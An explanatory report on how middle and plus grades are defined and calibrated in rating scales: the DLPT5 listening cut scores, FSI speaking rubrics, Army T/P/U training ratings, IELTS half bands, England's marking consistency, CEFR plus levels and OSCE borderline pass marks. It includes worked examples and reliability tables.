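Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, which in practice runs from about −4 to +4. The question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. The chance that someone with no ability guesses correctly is *c*, usually near 0.25 because each question has four options.

One level 1 question in the appendix has *a* = 0.74, *b* = −1.69 and *c* = 0.27. A person with an ability of −2 has a 57% chance of answering it correctly, and a person with an ability of −1 has a 78% chance.

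The developers average these chances over all the questions at a level. In the worked example, a listening test, 17 usable questions represent level 1. A person with an ability of −2 should answer 49.5% of them correctly, and a person at −1 should answer 78.2%. Repeating this for levels 1+, 2, 2+ and 3 gives five curves in total, each further along the ability scale than the one before. This order is the institute's main evidence that its levels are real, because it shows that the 2+ questions, as a group, are harder than the level 2 questions and easier than the level 3 questions.

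The difficulty of individual questions overlaps a great deal between levels. In the example, a person who has just reached level 2 has an 82% chance of correctly answering one of the level 3 questions and a 30% chance of correctly answering one of the level 2 questions. The Defense Language Institute Foreign Language Center acknowledges that this overlap is one of the hardest problems in testing with the ILR scale. An assigned level is therefore informative about the difficulty of a large group of questions but not very informative about the difficulty of a single question.

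### The 70% criterion

The curves show how performance rises with ability, and the institute sets the start of each level at the ability where a person can answer 70% of the questions in that level's pool. The same rule applies to base and plus levels, so a 2+ has its own questions and its own threshold. In the example, a person reaches 70% on the level 1 questions at an ability of −1.320, which becomes the cut score for level 1.

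The institute admits that its choice of 70% has little support. It chose the figure after consulting a few experts, who reasoned that people at a level should handle considerably more than half of its material but not all of it. According to a footnote, the figure derives from experience with very different tests and needs a more formal justification. By 2009 the institute had lowered it for Modern Standard Arabic, to 55% for listening and 65% for reading, pending further study.

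On four-option questions, someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 55% right on average, and someone who knows 60% will get 70%. A criterion of 55% is therefore especially hard to reconcile with "considerably more than half". The institute also uses roughly 70% on tests where people type their answers. Lucky guesses are much less likely on those tests, so the same percentage probably requires more comprehension.

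The choice of criterion affects the grades. If the institute applied a 55% criterion to the 17 level 1 questions in the example, the threshold would fall from −1.32 to about −1.82. That drop is larger than the width of level 1, which runs from −1.32 to −0.99. Calibration makes the boundary precise but doesn't give a strong reason for putting it there.

### From ability to raw scores

An examinee's reported score depends on the number of correct answers, so the institute has to convert the ability cut scores into raw scores. It selects 50 questions for a test form, calculates the probability that a person exactly at a threshold answers each one correctly, and adds the probabilities. For level 1 on Form A, the sum is 17.8, so an examinee needs at least 18 correct answers to earn a 1.

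| Boundary | Ability cut score | Expected correct answers, Form A | Lowest raw score for the higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0+ to 1 | −1.320 | 17.8 | 18 |
| 1 to 1+ | −0.992 | 20.8 | 21 |
| 1+ to 2 | −0.325 | 29.6 | 30 |
| 2 to 2+ | 0.101 | 36.2 | 37 |
| 2+ to 3 | 0.894 | 45.7 | 46 |

The method allows for differences in difficulty between a form and the full pool. Form A's 2+ questions are harder than average for their level, and its level 3 questions are easier. A person just reaching 2+ is expected to answer only 58% of the form's 2+ questions correctly and 55% of its level 3 questions, so a flat requirement of 70% on the 2+ questions would be too strict.

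A 2+ on this test means 37 to 45 correct answers, from any mixture of questions. One person might correctly answer all 26 questions up to level 2 and 11 of the 24 harder ones, while another might miss several easy questions and do better on the hard ones. The grade therefore describes overall ability and doesn't certify that a person reads or listens in the way the 2+ description sets out.

The calibration also sets where a plus level begins relative to its neighbors. In the example, 2+ begins about 35% of the way from the start of level 2 to the start of level 3, and 1+ begins about a third of the way from the start of level 1 to the start of level 2. Neither figure fits NATO's "more than halfway", although NATO's drafters may not have meant distance on a statistical ability scale. Plus levels can also cover a wide range of ability. The 2+ band spans 0.79 units, compared with 0.43 for the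 level 2 band.

The lowest plus level, 0+, is an exception because no pool of 0+ questions contributes to its cut score. The institute calculates how people with no ability would score by guessing and sets the cut score so that only 20% of them would get a 0+. On Form A, that takes 15 correct answers. The cut score only limits lucky guessing and isn't based on the written description of 0+, which is about memorized words and simple signs.

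### How often two forms give the same grade

The institute compared 118 people's grades on Form A and on a parallel Form B, which has the same raw-score bands. Each cell below shows the number of people with that pair of grades.

| Form A grade | B: 0 | B: 0+ | B: 1 | B: 1+ | B: 2 | B: 2+ | B: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0+ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
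| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1+ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| 2+ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The Defense Language Institute Foreign Language Center reports a kappa of 0.465 and an intraclass correlation of 0.918. It doesn't report exact agreement, but the table's diagonal adds up to 66 people, or 56%. Scores for another 46 people differ by one grade, which brings adjacent agreement to 112 people, or 95%, and nobody's scores differ by more than two grades.

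The intraclass correlation requires a number for each plus level. The institute's average grades, 18.83 and 18.88, match the ILR's data codes, in which a 2 is 20, a 2+ is 26 and a 3 is 30, so the calculation treats a 2+ as six-tenths of the way from 2 to 3. The choice of spacing hardly affects the result here. Spacing all seven grades equally gives about 0.91, and any sensible spacing would give a high figure because people's grades on the two forms are so close.

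The institute cares most about the line between 1+ and 2, because it affects graduation and pay. Twelve of the 118 people (10%) scored on different sides of it on the two forms, which the institute considered accurate enough. The rate was higher among the 45 people who scored 1+ or 2 on Form A, 11 of whom (24%) were on the other side on Form B.

People repeated plus levels about as often as comparable base levels, which suggests that plus levels are not inherently vague. Of the 52 people with a plus level on Form A, 28 (54%) got the same grade on Form B. The same was true of 19 of the 36 people (53%) at levels 1 and 2, the base levels that also have a grade on each side. The width of a grade's score band is a better guide to how often people repeat the grade than whether it is a plus level.

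| Form A grade | Correct answers | Width of band | Same grade on Form B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–14 | 15 | 10 of 12 |
| 0+ | 15–17 | 3 | 1 of 6 |
| 1 | 18–20 | 3 | 1 of 9 |
| 1+ | 21–29 | 9 | 9 of 18 |
| 2 | 30–36 | 7 | 18 of 27 |
| 2+ | 37–45 | 9 | 18 of 28 |
| 3 | 46–50 | 5 | 9 of 18 |

Only 2 of the 15 people in the two three-point bands got the same grade again, compared with 64 of 103 in the wider bands. Level 1 is a base level with a full description, a pool of reviewed questions and a calculated cut score. Even so, its grades were repeated less often than those at 2+, which also has all three but has a band three times as wide.

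The response formula suggests why. A person near the threshold of level 1 gets some easy questions right and guesses at many hard ones, so their number of correct answers typically varies by chance by about 3.2 points in either direction. Someone in the middle of level 1 would score within its three-point band only about 36% of the time. For someone in the middle of 2+, the chance variation is about 2.4 points and the band is nine points wide, so they would get a 2+ more than 90% of the time. The real variation is probably a little larger, because the formula treats answers to two questions about the same passage as independent.

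The practical remedies for this are a longer test with more questions near level 1, or a wider grade. A clearer description of level 1 would not help. Merging 0+ and 1 into a single six-point band would have raised the number of repeated grades among those 15 people from 2 to 9.

Removing middle grades doesn't always improve agreement so much. Merging each plus level into the base level below it, roughly what a country without plus levels does, raises exact agreement only from 66 people to 79 (67%) and kappa to about 0.51. Merging each into the base level above would give exact agreement for 99 people (84%) and a kappa of about 0.76.

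The two mergers differ because most changes in grade happened at the top edge of a plus level. Thirty-nine people crossed a line between a plus level and the next base level, such as the line between 2+ and 3, while only 19 crossed a line between a base level and its own plus level. The usual way of dropping plus levels, which counts a 2+ as a 2, therefore removes the boundaries that fewer people crossed. With so few people, this pattern may not hold on other tests, and counting a 2+ as a 3 would defeat the purpose of requiring a 3. But the gain from removing a middle grade does depend on which boundary is removed.

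These results come from one listening test, and several cells of the table contain only one or two people. One more repeat at level 1 would have doubled its rate from 1 in 9 to 2 in 9. Even if the true rate were a third, a rate of 1 in 9 or lower would occur about 14% of the time, so the data are compatible with the formula's prediction but can't confirm it. The same 118 people also supplied the data used to choose the questions and set the cut scores, which probably makes the two forms look more consistent than they would with new examinees. The 2007 appendix mentions a separate catalogue of statistics for other tests but doesn't yet give a reference for it.

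### Plus levels in spoken interviews

Speaking tests rely on human examiners. The Foreign Service Institute (FSI), which trains US diplomats, tried out a new scoring rubric on recorded tests in six languages. *An Overview of FSI's Speaking/Listening Rubric Pilot* (Sawyer, Grippando and colleagues, 2025) describes how 22 raters scored aspects such as listening comprehension and conversational fluency by moving a slider through three bands, called emerging, developing and demonstrating.

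The slider allowed very fine distinctions, but raters couldn't make them reliably. When the institute analyzed which score was most likely at each level of ability, the pattern did not hold with more than six levels. Raters also wanted the slider's positions defined more precisely, and one participant in a feedback session asked for a common standard for the middle point and for moving above it. The institute replaced the slider with six defined levels, a low and a high one in each band.

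To connect the new scores to ILR grades, Sawyer and colleagues sorted examinees by average rubric score and listed each person's original ILR grade next to it. The National Academies call this general approach "examinee-centered" because the cut scores come from people whose grades are already known. The DLPT5's cut scores depend instead on the questions and the 70% rule.

An extract with 15 examinees shows why plus levels are hard to place. Three people with an original grade of 1 had average scores between about 23 and 28, within the 1+ range of about 22 to 33. The only person with a 2+ averaged 40, between two people with a 2 who averaged 39 and 42.5. But there was a clear gap between the highest 1+ and the lowest 2. In this small extract, raters' scores separated the base levels better than they separated a base level from its own plus level. The DLPT5 listening forms showed the opposite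 pattern, so whether a plus level is harder to distinguish from the level below it or the level above it seems to depend on the test.

The full pilot gave more encouraging results. Differences between examinees accounted for 66% to 84% of the variation in scores, depending on the language. Differences in raters' overall strictness accounted for almost none of it in Chinese but 16% in Spanish. Sawyer and colleagues estimate the dependability of every cut score at 0.94 or higher, including the one between 2+ and 3. This index rises automatically as a cut score moves away from the average score, and it can be high even when raters give different grades to people close to the line, so it is not a rate of agreement.

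Where the sorted list didn't clearly divide two grades, the FSI team chose the cut score that moved examinees up. The military took the opposite approach with the DLPT5. The Defense Language Institute Foreign Language Center's *DLPT Relevant Information and Guides* explains that the institute's older tests erred on the generous side, but that the emphasis on readiness after the September 11, 2001 attacks led it to prefer errors on the strict side. Both policies are defensible, but a person just below a 3 could get a 3 under the first and a 2+ under the second, even if both agencies used the same written scale and each graded consistently.

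## The middle ratings for US Army training and readiness

US Army commanders rate their company or battalion as trained (T), practiced (P) or untrained (U) on each of its mission-essential tasks, such as carrying out an attack. P is the only intermediate score. The ratings guide what the unit trains next, and they are used in the readiness reports that help national leaders decide which forces to send to a crisis.

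Grading starts with a training and evaluation outline, a checklist that divides a task into steps and sub-steps. According to the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024), an evaluator marks a step GO if the unit completed it correctly and NO GO if it didn't, then gives an opinion on the whole task as a T, P or U. The unit's commander decides the official rating. The Army's training manual, *FM 7-0 Training* (2021), says commanders should give the checklists the most weight but also consider other feedback, including their own observations.

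### What P has meant

The definition of P has changed. An older version appears in *Army Training* (1991), an audit by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. The table compares the audit's definitions with those in the 2021 manual.

| Rating | Definition in 1991 | Definition in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| T | Performs the task to standard without significant shortcomings; needs only enough training to keep its skills | Advanced proficiency without significant shortcomings; needs minimal training to meet the standard |
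| P | Performs the task with some shortcomings, none severe enough to require complete retraining; needs only refresher training | Basic proficiency with shortcomings; may need significant training to meet the standard |
| U | Cannot perform the task to standard; needs training on every supporting task that it failed | Cannot perform the task; needs complete training |

In 1991, P stood for "needs practice" and meant that a unit needed only a refresher, whereas a unit rated P today may need significant training. Suppose a company handles half of an attack well and needs several weeks of work on the rest. It fits the 2021 definition of P but not the 1991 one, because it needs more than a refresher, so the share of units rated P in the two periods would not be comparable.

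For a few years the scale had three intermediate scores. *Training and Evaluation Outlines (T&EO)* (Foo, 2019), an Army Research Institute report, describes the 2016 edition of the manual, which expanded the scale to T (fully trained), T- (trained), P (practiced), P- (marginally practiced) and U. The Army was also introducing Objective T, a system meant to make training ratings more rigorous. The Army's director of training, Brig. Gen. Patrick Matlock, told Army Times that the Army already calculated personnel and equipment readiness rigorously but had been "more subjective" about training.

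The 2021 manual replaced the 2016 edition and returned to T, P and U. The Army National Guard's *Company Training Management* (2024), a guide for company commanders, uses the same three ratings. In August 2025 the Army announced a new circular on training and evaluation outlines in *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025). The announcement describes the circular as a fuller explanation of existing doctrine and mentions no new ratings, so T, P and U appear to still be in force.

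### The criteria matrix

Words such as "basic" and "significant" leave the boundaries of P unclear. The outlines therefore include a grid called the Objective Task Evaluation Criteria Matrix, which connects the overall rating to the conditions of the exercise and the results on individual steps. The Army school or branch responsible for a task sets its criteria. For an attack by an infantry rifle company, one of the Army National Guard's examples, an evaluator would work through these elements:

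| Element | What the evaluator considers |
|---|---|
| Operational environment | How demanding the simulated situation is, including the opposing force |
| Training environment | Whether the exercise is live, virtual or a computer simulation of whole forces |
| Leaders present | The share of the company's required leaders who take part |
| Soldiers present | The share of its required soldiers who take part |
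| External evaluation | Whether outsiders have evaluated the company in the past 12 months |
| Critical sub-steps | For a T, 100% must be GO |
| Leader sub-steps | For a T, at least 80% must be GO |
| Task assessment | T, P or U |

The two percentages make part of the boundary between P and T precise. Suppose the outline for an attack lists 12 critical sub-steps and 10 leader sub-steps. A company that gets a GO on all 12 critical sub-steps and 8 of the leader sub-steps meets both requirements for a T. A company that gets a GO on 11 critical sub-steps and all 10 leader sub-steps doesn't, although it failed only one sub-step and the first company failed two. The rule is sensible if the critical sub-steps really are critical.

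The Army National Guard guide explains these percentages only for T. The boundary between P and U depends on each task's matrix. Without that matrix, a reader who sees a P can't tell whether the company missed one critical sub-step or half of them.

A commander who disagrees with the evaluator may also raise the rating by one grade after talking to the next higher commander, or lower it without that conversation. One grade, from U to P or from P to T, is half the length of the scale. An official P can therefore come from an evaluator's U, P or T. The commander circles and initials the final rating on the outline, so the unit's records can show any change, but someone who receives only the letter can't see it.

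Requiring commanders to consult the higher commander before raising a rating is a reasonable safeguard against overly generous ratings. It will work less well if the higher commander also benefits from good ratings.

### Why the 1991 ratings were unreliable

GAO's auditors compared the reported proficiency of seven battalions with their performance at combat training centers, where units fight a dedicated opposing force under realistic conditions. All seven did worse at the centers than their readiness reports and evaluations at their home bases had indicated. The auditors didn't choose the battalions at random, but officials across the Army told them the pattern was well known.

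Part of the problem was the definitions. GAO found that commanders had to decide for themselves what counted as "significant", "some" or "severe", so units of similar ability could get different ratings. Commanders also had no clear rule for combining subtask ratings into an overall rating. One artillery commander rated the battalion as needing practice on four of seven fire support subtasks but as trained on the task overall. A task rated "needs practice" could have a few substandard subtasks or a majority of them.

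Officers at several units told the auditors that evaluators avoided writing down serious weaknesses because they didn't want to damage a commander's career. The evaluators often discussed those weaknesses informally instead. Better definitions of the ratings would not stop evaluators from leaving out weaknesses they had already recognized.

Finally, exercises at home bases were often too easy or too artificial to reveal what a unit could do. None of the exercises GAO observed simulated the loss of key leaders. One infantry unit marked an area as chemically contaminated by putting warning cards on the ground and trees, then held the exercise at night, when the soldiers couldn't see the cards. Even with perfectly defined ratings, an evaluator could learn little from such an exercise about how the unit would respond to a chemical attack.

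The comparison can't show how much each cause contributed, because the training centers had both harder conditions and more independent evaluators. But some of the gaps were too large to come from vague wording. One battalion was rated "trained," or "free of significant shortcomings," in reacting to a chemical attack, but at the training center 114 of the 125 soldiers whom evaluators observed reacted incorrectly.

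The Army's overall training ratings, which ran from C-1 to C-4, are further evidence that precise boundaries are not enough. Each rating was defined by the commander's estimate of how many days the unit would need to become fully trained.

| Rating | Estimated days of training needed |
|---|---|
| C-1 | 0–14 |
| C-2 | 15–28 |
| C-3 | 29–42 |
| C-4 | More than 42 |

The middle grades, C-2 and C-3, have clear boundaries, but the grades were based on a number of days that each commander guessed, and clear boundaries don't make a guess more accurate. Five of the seven battalions reported C-1 but had still not mastered many of their essential tasks at the end of a 14-day exercise at a training center. However, some Army officials considered the centers harder than real combat, so the commanders may have had an easier standard in mind.

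GAO recommended clearer criteria and a numerical rating scale. The Department of Defense doubted that numbers would help but commissioned the RAND Corporation to study the question. GAO later recorded that the Army would introduce a new assessment model in October 1992. The 2021 manual still defined T as free of "significant shortcomings".

### When most tasks get the same grade

A scale can also fail because evaluators rarely use its middle grade. The Joint Readiness Training Center, an Army combat training center, kept a database of ratings from its exercises. Foo reports that in data from five visiting units, more than 70% of company tasks were rated U.

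With 70% of tasks in one grade, two randomly chosen tasks would share a rating at least 53% of the time, compared with 33% if the three grades were equally common. The ratings may have been accurate, since the exercises were meant to be hard, but they did little to help a commander choose what to train first. In an earlier Army Research Institute report, *The Utility of the Training and Evaluation Outline Data Base*, Fober (1997) remarks that the detailed results gave no direction except to "train everything".

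The center then tried a five-point scale with a descriptor for every grade. A unit got a 1 (poor) if it completely lacked the proficiency to perform to standard and a 2 (weak) if it tried but couldn't meet all the standards. A 3 (adequate) meant it could perform to standard, a 4 (good) meant it exceeded some standards, and a 5 (excellent) meant it exceeded most of them.

These descriptors clearly separated a 2 from a 3, but a 2 covered a very wide range. A unit that missed one standard and a unit that missed nearly all of them could both get a 2, much as both could have been rated "needs practice" under the old system.

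Over nine training rotations, more than half of all subtask ratings were a 3. Average scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.3 for the ten platoon tasks that observers rated most often, and from 2.3 to 2.9 for the thirteen most common company tasks. With so many ratings, the differences between tasks were statistically significant, but Fober considered them too small to show which tasks needed more training.

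The cluster of identical ratings had moved from the bottom of the scale to the middle. Observers had previously marked most subtasks NO GO, and now they gave most of them at least a 3, meaning the unit met the standard. It seems more likely that observers were judging differently than that units had improved. Under the old system, observers also marked each standard within a subtask, and some subtasks had as many as 20. After they stopped, a single missed standard probably became less likely to count against the whole subtask.

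Individual observers also seem to have rated by their own standards. The units changed with each rotation, but an observer often stayed with the same position, such as the second platoon of B Company. Platoons in one position averaged between 4.4 and 4.9 for five rotations in a row. They averaged 4.9 in each of the last three, while none of the platoons in the other 17 positions averaged more than 3.7. A lenient observer explains this much better than a series of exceptional platoons, although the records didn't show when observers changed.

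Other observers used little of the scale. One platoon received 438 subtask ratings between 2 and 4, with a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32, which implies that nearly nine in ten were a 3.

Fober suspected that workload was part of the problem. The task "prepare for combat" alone had 23 subtasks, and observers filled in the forms after the exercise. Many observers thought nobody used the results. The report recommends fewer items rather than more grades. In a trial, 17 infantry instructors sorted 21 of the subtasks into six broader categories, and a majority agreed on where each one belonged. This shows that the list could be shorter, but not that shortening it would improve the ratings. The center had already stopped collecting the data.

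Foo's own study surveyed 106 Army leaders (40 officers and 66 noncommissioned officers) in 2015 and early 2016. Only 39.8% of those who answered the question on usage said they used the outlines at least 60% of the time when assessing a unit's tasks. Some participants commented that they didn't know about the outlines or what T, P and U meant, so even a well-written definition of P would have made no difference to them. Foo doesn't say how many made such comments, so they point to a problem but don't show how common it was.

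Leaders also reported in the survey whether they preferred GO/NO GO marks or numerical scores. For the main steps of a task, they had no clear overall preference. Officers leaned toward numbers and noncommissioned officers toward GO/NO GO, but the difference could have been due to chance. For sub-steps, leaders clearly preferred GO/NO GO. This makes sense, because a narrow action such as reporting a casualty leaves less room for partial success than a whole phase of an attack. The survey measured what leaders would accept and did not test which method produced more reliable ratings.

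Foo announced that the institute was developing behaviorally anchored five-point scales for the main steps. The 2019 report has no results from them. The training center's experience suggests that the scales would have to be tested for lenient scoring by observers and overuse of the middle grade, as well as for clear wording.

### Partial skill and missing evidence

Readiness reports also rate the same mission-essential tasks on a second scale of yes (Y), qualified yes (Q) and no (N). The Army National Guard says that T, P and U measure how well a unit has trained, while Y, Q and N are meant to reflect its actual potential to perform the task. A well-trained tank company whose tanks are all under repair could therefore deserve a T and an N.

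More importantly, the middle grades of the two scales can rest on different evidence. A P is a finding that a unit has shown some skill but has shortcomings, while a qualified yes can be a commander's prediction that the unit will succeed, even though nobody has yet observed it doing so.

An invented example shows why partial proficiency and uncertainty about proficiency need separate grades. Company E has attempted a task many times and succeeds half the time, more or less at random. Company F has never attempted it, and its commander thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always succeed and a 50% chance that it will always fail. Each company has a 50% chance of succeeding tomorrow, but if both received the same middle grade, the grade would not show whether a company is inconsistent or untested.

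| | Company E: partial skill | Company F: missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on one mission | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success on two missions in a row | 25% | 50% |
| What one more exercise would show | Very little | Whether the company can do the task |
| Best next step | Training | A test |

A headquarters that sees only the shared grade can't make the right choice for both companies. If it sends both to training, it may waste weeks on a company that has already mastered the task. If it tests both, it learns almost nothing new about E.

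In older Army practice, commanders could rate a task T, P, U or a question mark for unknown. The 2021 manual lists only T, P and U, so commanders have no separate rating for a task they lack good evidence about.

Under the criteria matrix, a unit may even get a P because evidence is missing. In the manual, proficiency in a mission-essential task includes performing it in complex environments and with an external evaluation. Suppose a company gets a GO on every step of an easy exercise without outside evaluators. If the matrix then limits it to a P, that is because nobody has seen the company perform the task under harder conditions, not because of any shortcoming in what it did. Another company could get a P because it failed several steps in a demanding exercise, and it would need quite different training.

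Evaluators do have a third mark for individual steps, N/A, which they can use either when a step didn't apply to the exercise or when they didn't observe it. Suppose a company gets a GO on nine of 12 critical sub-steps and an N/A on the other three. If the three didn't apply, the company got a GO on 100% of the relevant sub-steps. If they did apply but the evaluator didn't observe them, the company has shown success on only 75%, and its performance on the rest is unknown.

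Evidence can also go out of date. In GAO's study, a field artillery battalion replaced nearly 60% of the soldiers in key leadership positions soon after its exercise at a training center but continued to report C-1. A brigade training officer told the auditors that units normally carried over the previous month's rating unless training results showed a significant decline. A unit that trained little could therefore keep its rating for months.

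## Intermediate marks in educational examinations

School and language examinations also have middle grades without full definitions. But their examiners mark far more work than military evaluators do, and examination bodies have studied how consistently they mark it. Some of these bodies have also found ways to define or use a middle grade without a better description of it.

### Half bands and undescribed bands in IELTS

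The International English Language Testing System (IELTS) is an English test that many universities use in admissions. Its scores run from 1 to 9 in half-band steps. Speaking and Writing scores came only in whole bands until July 2007, when IELTS added half bands to make results more informative, according to the notice reposted in *Half Band Scores* (2007).

IELTS examiners give a whole band for each of four criteria, which for speaking are fluency, vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Half bands come from averaging the four with equal weight. A candidate with 7, 7, 6 and 6 gets a 6.5, and so does a candidate with 8, 8, 5 and 5, although the second is probably much harder to understand.

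Rounding also affects the result. In an example from the unofficial guide *How to do IELTS*, a speaking average of 6.25 becomes a 6. But an average of 6.25 over the four parts of the test gives an overall score of 6.5, according to the British Council. Research-intensive UK universities tend to require a 6.5 or 7, according to *Examining the linguistic aspects of speech* (Isaacs, Trofimovich and colleagues, 2015), so half a band can decide an application.

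In the IELTS speaking test, pronunciation bands 3, 5 and 7 have no descriptions of their own, so examiners refer to the neighboring bands. In IELTS's *Speaking Band Descriptors*, for example, a 7 requires all the positive features of band 6 and some, but not all, of those of band 8. The pronunciation scale had only bands 2, 4, 6 and 8 until 2008, when IELTS added the others.

For *The assessment of pronunciation and the new IELTS Pronunciation scale*, Yates, Zielinski and Pryor (2011) had 26 examiners score 12 recordings that IELTS had already scored 5, 6 or 7. The last two columns below are calculated from their published counts.

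| IELTS score | Own description? | Examiners gave the same score | Within one band | Examiners' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 39% | 94% | 5.1 |
| 6 | Yes | 42% | 91% | 6.3 |
| 7 | No | 30% | 74% | 6.1 |

On average, examiners scored the band 7 recordings slightly lower than the band 6 recordings. Each band had only four recordings, from speakers of Punjabi and Arabic, so one or two unusual speakers could explain this. The missing descriptions are probably not the whole problem, because examiners matched the official score only slightly more often on band 6 than on band 5.

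When unsure, some examiners chose the band that had a description. That band, Band 6, received 37% of all scores, and one examiner admitted to "choosing 6 as a default" when confused. Undescribed grades between described ones may therefore add less detail than the longer scale suggests.

Isaacs and colleagues had eight examiners rate the speech of 80 candidates. The examiners complained that bands 5 and 7 took longer to apply because each required reading two descriptions. One called the wording "a bit of a cop-out", but another found it easy to imagine what lies between speech that listeners can "generally" understand and speech that they can "easily" understand. In the statistical analysis, the descriptions that referred only to neighboring bands were poor predictors of the bands.

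In an introduction to that study, IELTS offers three possible explanations: the old scale had fewer bands, the new bands lack features of their own, or people can't routinely distinguish that many levels of pronunciation. It considers the evidence insufficient to choose between them. Bands 7 and 8 were especially hard to separate even though band 8 has its own description, so adding one for band 7 might not be enough.

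Every band in IELTS Writing has a description, but examiners had trouble with some of those too. In a survey of 436 examiners summarized in IELTS (2023), only 44% were confident in applying band 8 and 37% in applying band 9 when judging how well an essay answered the question. For vocabulary, they struggled to distinguish "rare" errors from "extremely rare" ones. IELTS reworded the descriptions and tested them with 103 examiners. Confidence at the top bands improved and scores hardly changed, so the new wording seems to have made the bands easier to apply without changing the standard much.

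### Choosing a mark within a level

Examiners in England often use a levels-based mark scheme for longer answers. *Review of Quality of Marking in Exams* (2013), by the exams regulator Ofqual, distinguishes these schemes from those that award marks for specific points. A six-mark question might have three levels, worth 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 marks, with a description for each level but not for each mark. The examiner first picks the level that fits best, then chooses a mark within it. An answer that only just fits the middle level gets a 3, and one that fits it securely gets a 4. Sample answers that senior examiners have marked help examiners choose between the two marks.

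No description separates a 3 from a 4, but the choice can lower a student's score by only one mark, which limits the harm. On many questions, though, examiners differ by a mark. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira compared six-mark questions in seven subjects in England with studies from other countries. In those studies, exact agreement ranged from 46% to 75%, and agreement within one mark from 87% to 98%. In England, exact agreement was broadly within its range, with geography near the bottom, and agreement within one mark was within or above its range.

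In England, exam boards check marking by including answers that senior examiners have already marked in each examiner's workload, typically about one in every 20, without identifying them. Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million comparisons between the two sets of marks from the summer 2017 examinations, including a small number from double-marked answers. They treated the senior examiners' mark as "definitive" and estimated how often a student would receive the grade that definitive marks would have produced.

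For whole qualifications, the probability ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one that combined English language and literature. The probability of a grade no more than one away was above 0.95 in every case. Probabilities were higher for a whole qualification than for its separate papers because generous and harsh marks partly cancel out.

Results are more consistent where each grade covers a wider range of marks, as with the score bands on the military listening test. Some of the difference in consistency between subjects may therefore come from how far apart their grade boundaries are.

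Some answers have more than one legitimate mark, but the boards record only one, so a probability of 0.52 doesn't mean that 48% of grades are wrong. If a scheme reasonably allows either a 3 or a 4, this measure counts one of them as a miss. The figures could be too favorable, though, if the boards choose answers that are unusually easy to mark. In other Ofqual research, where examiners marked the same 100 complete scripts, the spread of marks was a little larger.

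Figures from appeals are even harder to interpret. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors* calculates that reviews after the summer 2025 examinations found errors in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components checked. Schools and students are more likely to request a review when a mark looks wrong, so the error rate among all components is probably much lower.

### Using data to place a description

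The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) has six main levels, from A1 for beginners to C2, and three plus levels, A2+, B1+ and B2+. A learner at B1+ is very strong for B1 but doesn't yet meet the minimum standard for B2. The plus levels are much like those on the US military scale, but the CEFR's developers used data to decide which descriptions belonged at each level.

In the 1990s, the linguist Brian North and colleagues in Switzerland collected short statements about what a learner can do, many from existing scales. In workshops, teachers sorted the statements by level, which exposed unclear ones. Teachers then used the better statements to rate their own students. A statement counted as easy if teachers thought nearly all their students could do what it described, and hard if they thought only the best students could.

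The developers used a Rasch model, which is related to the formula behind the military listening test but simpler, to convert these ratings into difficulty values. They then divided the scale into bands of roughly equal width, and some of these bands became the plus levels.

Suppose someone writes a statement for B2, but teachers rate it only slightly above the B1 statements. The developers can move it to B1+, so its place on the scale no longer depends on the writer's guess.

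The method has limits. The data are teachers' opinions of their students, and North and Jones's *Further Material on Maintaining Standards across Languages, Contexts and Administrations* lists teachers' interpretation of the levels among the issues that affect the accuracy of such ratings. A statement's difficulty also doesn't specify how well or how often a learner must do something for it to count. Although the bands are about equally wide, an employer may care much more about the step from B1+ to B2 than about the step from B1 to B1+.

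The Council of Europe's *CEFR Companion volume* replaces the 2001 descriptions and adds a level below A1, after four years of development, validation and consultation.

### Setting a pass mark with borderline grades

Medical schools use a grade that is meant to express doubt. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between stations and perform a task at each, such as taking a patient's history. The first OSCE, in 1975, had 18 stations and two rest stops, according to *Measuring the Effect of Using a Borderline Students' Characteristics Model*.

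At each station, an examiner fills in a checklist and also gives an overall rating, such as fail, borderline or pass. The school uses all the examiners' ratings to find the checklist score that corresponds to a performance on the edge of acceptable. A borderline rating doesn't decide whether that student passes.

*How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* describes two ways to set a pass mark. In the borderline-group method, the pass mark is the average checklist score of the students rated borderline. In the borderline-regression method, the school fits a straight line to all students' ratings and checklist scores, and the pass mark is the checklist score where the line reaches the borderline rating.

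Here is an invented station with ten students.

| Overall rating | Number used for the line | Checklist scores out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 1 | 7, 9 |
| Borderline | 2 | 9, 12 |
| Pass | 3 | 13, 14, 15 |
| Good | 4 | 16, 17, 18 |

The borderline-group pass mark is the average of 9 and 12, or 10.5. The best-fitting line is 4.74 + 3.06 × rating, which gives a pass mark of 10.9 at a rating of 2. Under either method, a student needs 11 points, so one borderline student passes and the other fails.

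If the borderline student with 12 points had scored 16, the borderline-group pass mark would have risen by 2 points to 12.5. The regression pass mark would have risen only to 11.4, because the other nine students also affect the regression line.

Both methods work better with more examinees, because chance differences average out. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* calls the need for many examinees a key limitation of the regression method. *Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method and borderline regression* found no significant difference between the two methods' pass marks for 107 examinees at a Korean medical school.

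Students' total scores contain some error even when the pass mark is stable. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* therefore adds one standard error of measurement, the typical chance variation in a student's total, to the overall regression pass mark. The standard error was roughly half the standard deviation of students' totals, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.75. Adding it means fewer students pass by luck, but more students who deserve to pass will fail.

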